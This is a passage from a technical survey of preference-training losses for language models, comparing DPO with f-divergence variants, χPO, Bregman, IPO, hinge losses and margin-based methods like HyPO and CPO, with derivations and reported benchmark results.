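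$$\frac{d(x, y_l) - d(x, y_w)}{d(x, y_l) + d(x, y_w)}$$

A positive value means that winners tend to be closer to the prompt than losers. This is a quick check of whether the embeddings match the raters' preferences, but closeness to the prompt is a poor measure of quality, since an answer that merely repeats the question would be closest.

They also use this measure to choose a kernel, with less success. One rule selects the polynomial kernel when the measure and the ratio $d(x, y_w)/d(x, y_l)$ are both near zero. But if the ratio is near zero, the measure is near 1, so no dataset can meet both conditions.

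A distance used in traffic simulation passed a check of this kind. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) ranked simulated traffic by how closely its behavior resembled recorded human driving. Their preference distance tracked realism better than displacement error, the average distance between simulated and recorded positions. A car that brakes a second late may still drive realistically but end up many meters from its recorded position, so its displacement error may be larger than that of a car that strays half a meter from its recorded path and scrapes a parked one.

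Embedding distance can also fail such a check. In a 2026 study of text preferences, it correlated negatively with the gap between the raters' scores. Using it to measure preference strength would therefore have tended to put more emphasis on the weaker preferences.

### Fair comparisons in metric learning

Metric learning had a similar debate about whether new losses or other choices explained better results. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers had compared a new loss on a stronger network with an old loss on a weaker one, or had used the test data to decide when to stop training. When Musgrave and colleagues used the same network and hyperparameter search for every loss, the newer losses were only marginally better than the contrastive and triplet losses from many years earlier. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance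 in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion.

Some differences between losses remain under matched conditions. *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, the 2025 study that also measured how many examples stay active, found better classification and retrieval with triplet loss than with contrastive loss on four image datasets. But it compared only those two losses, so it doesn't contradict the finding that most of the claimed progress came from sources other than the loss.

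The lesson about fair comparison also applies to preference training. A new kernel should be compared with a plain squared distance that uses the same features, pairs and amount of tuning, and DrPO's main comparison doesn't meet this standard. The finding that losses hardly differ is less certain to apply. In metric learning, the loss trains the features, so the network can adapt to whichever distance the loss uses. When the feature extractor is frozen, training the generator for longer can't add a property that the features miss.

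## Changing the divergence while keeping the likelihood

The distances in the last two sections compare outputs, such as two images, whereas a divergence compares two policies using only the probabilities they give each output. It ignores how similar the outputs are. Moving probability from an answer to a close paraphrase changes the divergence as much as moving it to an unrelated answer that the reference policy makes equally probable.

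In the RLHF objective, the divergence is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. DPO uses the KL divergence, and replacing it changes how the loss uses the likelihood, but not the likelihood itself. The word is also used in other ways in this literature. For example, *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) describes losses that estimate a divergence between preferred and rejected answers.

### From a penalty to a loss

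Write $u = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed an output's probability. An f-divergence averages some function $f$ of this ratio over the reference policy's outputs:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(u), \qquad f(1) = 0$$

The function $f(u) = u \log u$ gives DPO's penalty, the reverse KL divergence. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens with other functions and names the resulting method f-DPO.

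Suppose the optimal policy gives every output some probability. Moving a little probability from one output to another then can't improve the objective, so the marginal value $r(x,y) - \beta f'(u)$ must be the same for all outputs. Call this shared value $\lambda(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(u) + \lambda(x)$$

The winner and loser have the same $\lambda(x)$, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss for one pair is

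$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\big)$$

For reverse KL, $f'(u) = \log u + 1$. The 1 cancels, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

The optimal policy gives every output some probability if $f'(u)$ falls to minus infinity as the probability ratio $u$ approaches zero. Near zero, the gain from raising an output's probability then outweighs any difference in reward. The chi-squared penalty, $f(u) = \frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2$, doesn't meet this condition because its slope at zero is −1. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the optimal policy for such cases, which assigns zero probability to every output whose reward is below some threshold. Two outputs with different rewards can then both have a ratio of zero, so the reward can't be recovered from the ratio. Adding a KL term to the chi-squared penalty solves this problem.

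### Four divergences compared

The table gives the function that each version applies to the ratio, without constants that cancel.

| Divergence | Function of $u$ | $u = 0.1$ | $u = 1$ | $u = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log u$ | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | −10 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | −1.70 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | $u + \log u$ | −2.20 | 1 | 12.30 |

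A ratio of 10 is a small change for a long text. Over 200 tokens, it takes only a 1.2% increase in each token's probability.

The gradient of the loss with respect to an output's log-probability depends on the slope of this function, $u f''(u)$, as well as on $\beta$ and the pair's usual weight.

| Divergence | Slope | $u = 0.1$ | $u = 1$ | $u = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
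| Forward KL | $1/u$ | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $1/(1+u)$ | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | $1 + u$ | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |

Forward KL gives the most gradient weight to outputs that have become rarer than under the reference policy, while chi-squared plus KL gives the most to those that have become more common. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the divergence. At the start of training, when the policy still matches the reference, chi-squared plus KL gives each output twice the weight that DPO does at the same $\beta$.

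In the earlier example, raters choose the winner 90% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$. If the loser's probability stays fixed, DPO has to multiply the winner's by 3.5 billion, and chi-squared plus KL has to multiply it by only 20. Forward KL can't match the raters by raising the winner's probability alone, because its function never rises above zero. It has to lower the loser's probability, and dividing it by 23 is enough. Jensen-Shannon also has to lower the loser's probability, but by a factor of about 7 billion.

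Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences between dialogue answers. Reverse KL gave the highest preference accuracy (67.2%) and the least varied answers. Jensen-Shannon's accuracy was nearly as high, at 66.8%. Forward KL gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy was only 54.3%.

In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the same kind of data. They used GPT-4 to judge the models' answers against the ones raters had preferred.

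| Training | Win rate | Entropy (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.5% | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| Forward KL | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 52.0% | 2.72 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 53.5% | 2.37 |

These win rates are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 prompts. With that many prompts, each rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so only forward KL is clearly worse than the others. Training with it barely changed the model, probably because its loss becomes small after a modest fall in the rejected response's probability.

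The choice of divergence may matter less when training keeps collecting new comparisons. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in this setting, the total shortfall from the best policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This holds for every $f$ that meets the conditions for f-DPO, although the constant multiplying the logarithm depends on $f$.

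### Chi-squared preference optimization

A model trained on a fixed dataset can keep improving on its learned reward while its answers get worse, because that reward is unreliable for answers the data hardly cover. This is called over-optimization. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty can make an answer up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as before. Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to 11 times. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log u$ in DPO with $u + \log u$ and clips the difference between the two implicit rewards.

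The chi-squared divergence is a natural penalty because it measures how much a policy can magnify errors in the reward. Let $\delta(y)$ be the error for one answer. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error over the trained policy's answers satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(u\,|\delta|\big) \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(u^2)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\delta^2)}$$

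The last factor is small if the learned reward is accurate on answers from the reference policy, which generated the data. The factor before it is the square root of 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, so penalizing the divergence limits how much this factor can magnify reward errors.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the expected reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of any policy $\bar\pi$ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the average of $\bar\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over answers sampled from $\bar\pi$. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy whose answers the reference often produces, including the reference itself. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the model could express.

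The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the model can express the optimal policy and that its implicit rewards are bounded. It also assumes that both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, since many popular datasets contain other models' answers. The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on $C$, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be cyclic.

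In a small example adapted from the χPO paper, the reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, a poor one 40% of the time and two rare ones 5% each. The true rewards are 0.5 for the safe answer, 1 for the first rare answer and 0 for the others. Ten comparisons have a 12% chance of including neither rare answer. Suppose this happens, and training settles on a reward that swaps the values of the two rare answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's policy gives the second rare answer 94% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.03. χPO's policy gives it 26% of the time and gets 0.36, compared with 0.30 for the reference. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would bring DPO up to 0.33, so χPO's main advantage here is that a small $\beta$ does far less damage.

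Experiments on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model show the same pattern. The win rates are against a fixed baseline, with GPT-4o as judge.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

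χPO's stronger push at the start can't explain this, since that is equivalent only to doubling $\beta$. After four passes, χPO with $\beta = 0.005$ still beat DPO with a $\beta$ ten times as large. But at DPO's usual setting, one pass with $\beta = 0.05$, the two methods were practically tied. χPO is therefore most useful when training will be long or there is little opportunity to tune $\beta$.

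### Functions that aren't convex

An f-divergence normally requires a convex $f$, but f-DPO doesn't. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that a smooth $f$ whose slope has a limit at zero gives an f-DPO loss exactly when that limit is minus infinity. The derivation only compares marginal values at an optimum, which must be equal whether or not $f$ is convex.

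Pipano and colleagues also looked for functions that resist likelihood displacement. The loss contains only answers from the dataset, so it would be the same if the objective penalized changes only in those answers' probabilities. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any in it, this narrower penalty leaves every answer in the dataset with a ratio no higher than the point where $f$ is smallest. That point is 0.37 for $u \log u$ and 0.57 for χPO's function, so the winner's probability falls. They therefore recommend functions whose minimum is at 1 or above, a condition they present as necessary but not sufficient.

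However, the location of the minimum depends on how one writes $f$. Adding a multiple of $u - 1$ moves the minimum without changing the divergence or the loss. For example, $u \log u - u + 1$ gives the DPO loss and has its minimum at 1, so DPO can meet the condition too. We therefore can't use the condition to identify which losses resist displacement.

The SquaredPO loss uses $f(u) = \frac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$, where $u$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. This replaces $\log u$ in DPO with $(\log u)/u$. When a preferred response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, the slope of $(\log u)/u$ with respect to $\log u$ is 33 times what it was at the start, so the loss pushes the response's probability back up strongly. The slope becomes negative when $u$ exceeds about 2.7, and the loss then pushes preferred responses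 down and rejected responses up.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with $\beta = 0.01$ and measured win rates against the model before training.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO didn't deteriorate, but it was barely better than the untrained model. One likely reason is that it can match the raters' preferences with very little change to the model's probabilities. With this $\beta$, it can match a 90% preference by dividing the loser's probability by about 55, whereas DPO needs a preference gap of 220 nats. The settings were standard for DPO and nobody tuned them for SquaredPO, so a smaller $\beta$ might help it learn more.

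SquaredPO greatly reduced displacement. Under DPO, 99.6% of the winners whose probability fell during the first pass kept losing probability in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second test, with a smaller model and different data, the figures were 35.6% and 1.6%. Winners still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.

### Estimating a ratio from the data

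f-DPO changes which policy is optimal. Kim, Bae and colleagues keep DPO's optimal policy and change how the loss measures the remaining error. For each pair, they define one ratio from the raters' choices and one from the model:

$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{p(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}{p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}, \qquad R_\theta = \left(\frac{u_l}{u_w}\right)^{\beta}$$

If raters choose the winner 90% of the time, $R_{\text{data}}$ is 1/9. At DPO's optimum the two ratios are equal for every pair. Their method, Bregman preference optimization (BPO), measures the mismatch with a convex function $h$:

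$$h(R_{\text{data}}) - \Big(h(R_\theta) + (R_{\text{data}} - R_\theta)\,h'(R_\theta)\Big)$$

This is the gap between $h$ at $R_{\text{data}}$ and a straight line that touches $h$ at $R_\theta$, so it is zero only when the ratios match. A single recorded choice doesn't reveal $R_{\text{data}}$, but the average loss doesn't need it. Multiplying the frequency of one ordering by $R_{\text{data}}$ gives the frequency of the opposite ordering, for which the model's ratio is $1/R_\theta$. The average of $h'(R_\theta)R_{\text{data}}$ is therefore the average of $h'(1/R_\theta)$, and up to a constant the loss is the average of

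$$h'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(1/R_\theta)$$

One choice of $h$ gives DPO. Other choices have the same optimum if the model is flexible enough, but they weight pairs differently. The version that worked best, SBA, has an adjustable exponent $\lambda$. When the model already orders a pair correctly at odds of 10 to 1, SBA with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the pair a weight of 0.80, compared with 0.09 in DPO. SBA's weight keeps growing as the odds rise. If the data contain each pair in only one order, as is usual, nothing in the loss for that pair stops the odds from rising further.

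SBA still did well in tests. In the dialogue comparison above, it beat DPO on both quality and variety, with a win rate of 57.0% and an entropy of 3.01. On Reddit summaries, it won 61.0% of the time, against DPO's 47.0%. When Kim, Bae and colleagues applied it to SimPO's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, rose from 53.7% to 55.9%. Combining the weighting with another divergence, Jensen-Shannon, raised the dialogue win rate from 52.0% to 55.0%.

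### Errors in the likelihood

Every version of the loss depends on the policy only through $u_w$ and $u_l$, so a wrong likelihood affects them all. Changing the divergence can make the error worse. If the program overestimates $\log u$ by a small amount, the score changes by that amount times $\beta$ times the slope in the second table. At a ratio of 10, the resulting error in the score is therefore 11 times as large for χPO as for DPO.

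In DPO, an error in $\log u$ that is the same for the winner and loser also cancels, because DPO subtracts one log ratio from the other. It does not cancel under the other three divergences. For example, if the true ratios are 10 and 0.1 and both estimates of $\log u$ are 1 nat too high, DPO's preference gap stays at 4.6, but the corresponding difference in χPO rises from 14.5 to 31.5. The error also cancels in BPO when it uses the ordinary $R_\theta$, which depends only on $u_l/u_w$.

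This matters most for diffusion models, whose likelihoods are approximate. An error of 10 nats in a log-likelihood multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 22,000, and estimates for diffusion language models can be off by far more than that. Other divergences may still be useful for diffusion models, since *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which they improved the trade-off between performance and diversity.

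No choice of $f$ helps with a deterministic generator that produced neither recorded output, because the ratio $u$ is still zero divided by zero. Replacing the likelihood with a distance gives a usable ratio, but it contains the normalizing constants $C(m)$ and $C(m_0)$ for the outputs of the trained and reference models. These constants cancel between winner and loser in DPO but generally don't with the other three divergences, so the program would have to compute them or use a distance for which the two constants are equal.

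## Setting the target margin and the shape of the loss

A preference loss compares winner and loser through a single number, the preference gap $g$, whether the scores come from a likelihood, a distance or a divergence. The shape of the loss determines how strongly each pair changes the model and at what gap that effect ends. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats the common losses as one family, in which training minimizes the average of some convex function of the scaled gap $u = \beta g$. That function also controls how strongly the loss holds the policy near the reference, and its effect differs from that of the KL penalty in RLHF.

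### Logistic, hinge and squared losses

DPO uses the logistic loss. The hinge loss comes from SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), and the squared loss from IPO (identity preference optimization):

$$\text{logistic: } \log(1+e^{-u}) \qquad \text{hinge: } \max(0,\, 1-u) \qquad \text{squared: } \big(u - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2$$

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap upward, measured as minus the slope of the loss in $u$. A negative number means training pushes the gap back down.

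| Scaled gap $u$ | Gap in nats at $\beta = 0.1$ | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 0.88 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.18 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.05 | 0 | −5 |

Only the logistic loss keeps widening the gap $u$ however large it gets. The hinge loss stops at $u = 1$, and the squared loss pulls any gap above 0.5 back to 0.5. The squared loss's gradient also grows without limit the further a pair is in the wrong order, so a few mislabeled pairs can dominate a batch.

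The original hinge method, *SLiC-HF* (2023), applies the margin to raw log-probabilities, with no reference policy, and adds an ordinary language-modeling loss to keep the model near its starting point. *Cal-DPO* (2024) instead writes the hinge in terms of DPO's gap, as above, which makes the three losses easier to compare.

### What near-certain labels do

Suppose many raters compare the same two answers, and a share $p$ of them choose the first. The data then contain the pair in both orders, and each loss has a best gap between the first answer and the second. For the logistic loss, it is the log-odds of $p$ divided by $\beta$. For the squared loss, it is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best gaps in nats are:

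| Share choosing the first answer | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 100% | No limit | 10 or more | 5.0 |

With the hinge loss, a model learns only which answer the majority prefers. With the logistic loss it also learns how strong the preference is, but the log-odds grow without limit as $p$, the share of raters who prefer that answer, approaches 1. In most datasets each pair has only one label, so the observed share is always 100%, even when a second rater might well have disagreed. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) explains that DPO then pushes the gap ever higher. Changing $\beta$ changes how fast the gap grows but no longer sets a stopping point, so the KL penalty has no influence on where training would eventually end.

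RLHF has the same problem in principle, because its reward model learns from the same labels. In practice, the reward model usually gives finite rewards, so the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this separate reward model as an important source of regularization that is lost when it is removed.

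IPO avoids the problem by maximizing the probability that the policy's answer beats one from a fixed policy $\mu$, minus a KL penalty. A win probability can't exceed 1, so the optimal gap between two answers can't exceed $1/\beta$. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts this with DPO's implicit reward, which has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL term. IPO also doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so it can handle cyclic preferences. However, its optimum depends on $\mu$, the model that wrote the competing answers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence explicit.

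Limiting the gap doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Both probabilities can still drift far, including downward.

### Do gaps run away in practice?

The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-u}$, where $u$ is the scaled gap, so the gap grows only with the logarithm of training time. Going from 3 to 6 takes about 20 times as many steps as reaching 3 did. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked the curvature of the loss, $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, which starts at 0.250. It averaged 0.237 over most of a DPO run, which corresponds to a scaled gap of just under 0.5. Some pairs must have had much larger gaps, but the typical pair was far from a runaway gap.

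Qu and colleagues in fact regard the fading push as the problem. Their method, LSC-DPO, lowers $\beta$ whenever the average scaled gap in a batch rises above a target, and raises it when the gap falls below:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\, e^{-\eta\,(\beta \bar g - u^*)}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the batch's average gap, $u^*$ is the target and $\eta$ is the speed of adjustment. This adjustment raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama3-8B, and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. Predetermined schedules for $\beta$ reached at most 20.3% on Llama3-8B.

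IPO was designed to stop DPO from widening the margin too far, and LSC-DPO to stop it from easing off too early. The comparisons so far mostly favor widening the margin further. The table gives length-adjusted win rates from Qu and colleagues and from *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC-HF) |
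|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, Llama3-8B | 19.2% | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Qu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 17.2% | 14.9% | 12.5% |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.8% | 38.3% | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.5% | 24.0% | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 67.8% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.3% | 25.1% | Not tested |

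IPO beat DPO on only one of six models. One possible reason is that IPO's target margin is the same for every pair. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5 nats, or 0.025 nats per token for a pair of 200-token answers, and IPO pushes larger margins back down. A smaller $\beta$ would raise the target, so some of the difference may be due to tuning. Repeated passes over the same data could also change the ranking, since DPO got much worse after four passes in the χPO experiments.

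### The reference policy sets DPO's margin

Splitting the gap $g$ into two parts shows which answer the policy itself makes more probable. Write $\delta_\theta$ for the policy's raw gap, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy's. The DPO loss for one pair is then $\log(1 + e^{-\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}})})$. Dividing by $\beta$ and letting $\beta$ grow gives

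$$\max(0,\; \delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta_\theta)$$

DPO's loss is a soft version of a hinge loss whose target margin for each pair is the reference policy's gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. The margin therefore varies from pair to pair, and it is negative when the reference policy gives the rejected response a higher probability.

The target is soft because the gradient weight falls gradually around it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.73 when the policy is 10 nats below the target, 0.50 at the target and 0.27 when it is 10 nats above, so training continues well past the target.

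Take a pair with a reference gap of −6, so that the reference makes the loser about 400 times as probable as the winner. Let the true reward difference be 0.4, which means that 60% of raters choose the winner, and let $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy under the RLHF objective has the raw gap

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta} = -6 + \frac{0.4}{0.1} = -2$$

The optimum still makes the loser about seven times as probable as the winner. This is how the KL penalty should work. At this $\beta$, a 60% majority isn't enough to overturn a 400-to-1 preference in the reference model. With $\beta$ below 0.067, the winner would be more probable than the loser.

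IPO can also leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO's target for the raw log-probability gap between the two responses is the reference model's gap plus a constant. At $\beta = 0.1$ the constant is 5, so even if raters were unanimous, IPO would raise this pair's gap only from −6 to −1.

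### Do DPO and RLHF have different optima?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build on cases like this one. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the RLHF optimum ranks the winner first in every pair, which requires

$$\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

When a pair violates this condition, they conclude, the two methods pursue fundamentally different objectives.

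We can test this on the example, in which the first answer wins 60% of the comparisons and the second wins 40%. At a raw gap of −2, the scaled gap is 0.4, the model's predicted preference for the first answer is exactly 60%, and the average DPO loss is 0.6735. At a raw gap of zero, the model predicts 65% and the loss rises to 0.6783. DPO's minimum is therefore at −2, the same as RLHF's, although the pair violates the condition.

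The identity between reward and log-probability ratio holds whatever the sign of $\delta^*$, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. One of their formulas also gives DPO the same optimum as RLHF. Their proof that the objectives differ starts from the RLHF optimum, moves some probability from the less preferred response to the more preferred one, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it counts only the comparisons that the more preferred response won. Including the other 40% makes the loss rise instead. The proof also never uses the assumption that the condition is violated. If it were valid, it would therefore also show that the methods differ when the condition holds, which contradicts the first half of the theorem.

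DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons cover and connect all outputs, and the policy can represent any distribution. The finding concerns which output that shared optimum ranks first. With one label per pair, DPO pushes the gap past −2 and on without limit for every pair, regardless of which output the reference prefers.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference gaps have a standard deviation of 47 nats, while the reward term, $(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))/\beta$, averages 0.20. The average reward difference is therefore 0.02, at which raters would choose the winner 50.5% of the time. Raters are rarely that indifferent, so the rewards probably aren't on the Bradley-Terry scale. If raters chose every winner 75% of the time, the reward term would be 11 nats, and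 about 37% of pairs would violate the condition if the gaps were normally distributed.

Length may explain many of these cases, because a longer winner often has a lower total log-probability than a shorter loser even if the model writes in the winner's style. So a negative raw gap doesn't always mean the model tends to give worse answers.

### Two ways to remove negative margins

The gradient can fade before the policy prefers the winner, a problem that Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. How much it has faded when the raw gap reaches zero depends on $\beta$ times the reference gap. In the example above, the weight is still 0.35 at that point. For a pair that starts with a raw gap of −47, one standard deviation below zero, the weight is only 0.009.

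Yuan and colleagues change one term of the loss. Their method, HyPO, replaces $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \delta_{\text{ref}})$, so a reference that prefers the loser counts as neutral. In the example, this moves the optimum from −2 to about 1.7. (The 40% of comparisons with the opposite label keep their original margin of 6.)

After training on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated answers, the DPO policy gave the winner the higher probability in 55.9% of evaluation pairs, compared with 60.4% for HyPO. Without its other additions, HyPO scored 4.7 points above DPO on average across two Llama-3 models. A better starting reference would not have fully replaced HyPO, because even a model already trained with SimPO gave the loser the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. HyPO's drawback is its sensitivity to label noise, since it trains harder than DPO on a wrong label when the reference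 is right.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) takes a related approach. It penalizes the answer the reference model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, but only while the policy still ranks the loser above the winner.

The remedy of Yang and colleagues is constrained preference optimization (CPO), which is unrelated to the older contrastive preference optimization with the same abbreviation. They add $\gamma$ times the average raw gap to the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation gives the loss

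$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}}) - m\big), \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The margin can't work as printed for long texts. A 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token has a probability of $e^{-200}$, so $m$ would be around $10^{86}$ and every pair would have a gradient weight of 1. The experiments probably used a milder margin. Yang and colleagues also discuss a constant margin of $2\gamma$, which is 0.5 at their preferred setting of $\gamma = 0.25$.

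They prove that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the optimum rank every winner first. Their formula adds $m/\beta$ to the optimal raw gap, so a margin of 0.5 would raise the gap in the example from −2 to 3. But the loss subtracts the margin from the winning answer's score in every comparison, so the 40% of comparisons with the opposite label also pull the gap down more strongly. With both orders counted, the optimal gap rises only to −0.7. Raising it to zero takes a margin of 0.71, while the formula gives 0.2.

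CPO did well in tests all the same:

| Starting model | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| After training on rejected answers from 20% of the data | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| The same with 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| The same with 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a newer judge for the last three rows. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. The large gains with deliberately damaged models suggest that extra pressure helps when the reference is bad. They don't show that this particular margin is needed, since lowering DPO's $\beta$ would also let the policy move further from a bad reference.

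Yang and colleagues propose a stricter variant as well, E-CPOC, which they did not test. Its loss has the raw-gap target

$$\delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\tau}\log\big(1 + e^{\tau(\gamma - \delta_{\text{ref}})}\big) = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\big(e^{\tau\delta_{\text{ref}}} + e^{\tau\gamma}\big)$$

This smooth version of $\max(\delta_{\text{ref}}, \gamma)$ is exactly the smooth form of HyPO's target, so HyPO's results are the closest available evidence for E-CPOC. Yang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Clipping the reference gap at zero gave a win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO with the same judge.

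### Fixed and per-example margins

A developer can also choose a margin directly. Sun and colleagues write the general form as

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores after multiplying by $\beta$. The gradient weight becomes $\sigma(m - u)$, so a positive margin makes every pair count for more and delays the point at which a pair fades. At $u = 0$, a margin of 0.5 raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.62.

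SimPO applies one fixed margin to the difference in average log-probability per token for every pair, so the corresponding gap in total log-probability grows with length. With $\beta = 2$, a margin of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 nats per token, or 50 nats for two 200-token answers. HyPO's optional fixed margin is 10 nats in total, whatever the length.

SimPO's lead over DPO is weak evidence about the effect of its margin, because SimPO also drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over tokens. Yuan and colleagues isolated the margin's effect by removing the fixed margin from HyPO, which lowered scores by 1.5 points on average.

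DPO with an offset (ODPO), which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, keeps DPO's implicit rewards but sets a larger target gap between them when one answer is much better than the other. This requires a measure of how much better the answer is, such as a reward model's scores. If the measure is good, the margin restores information that the preference label alone leaves out.

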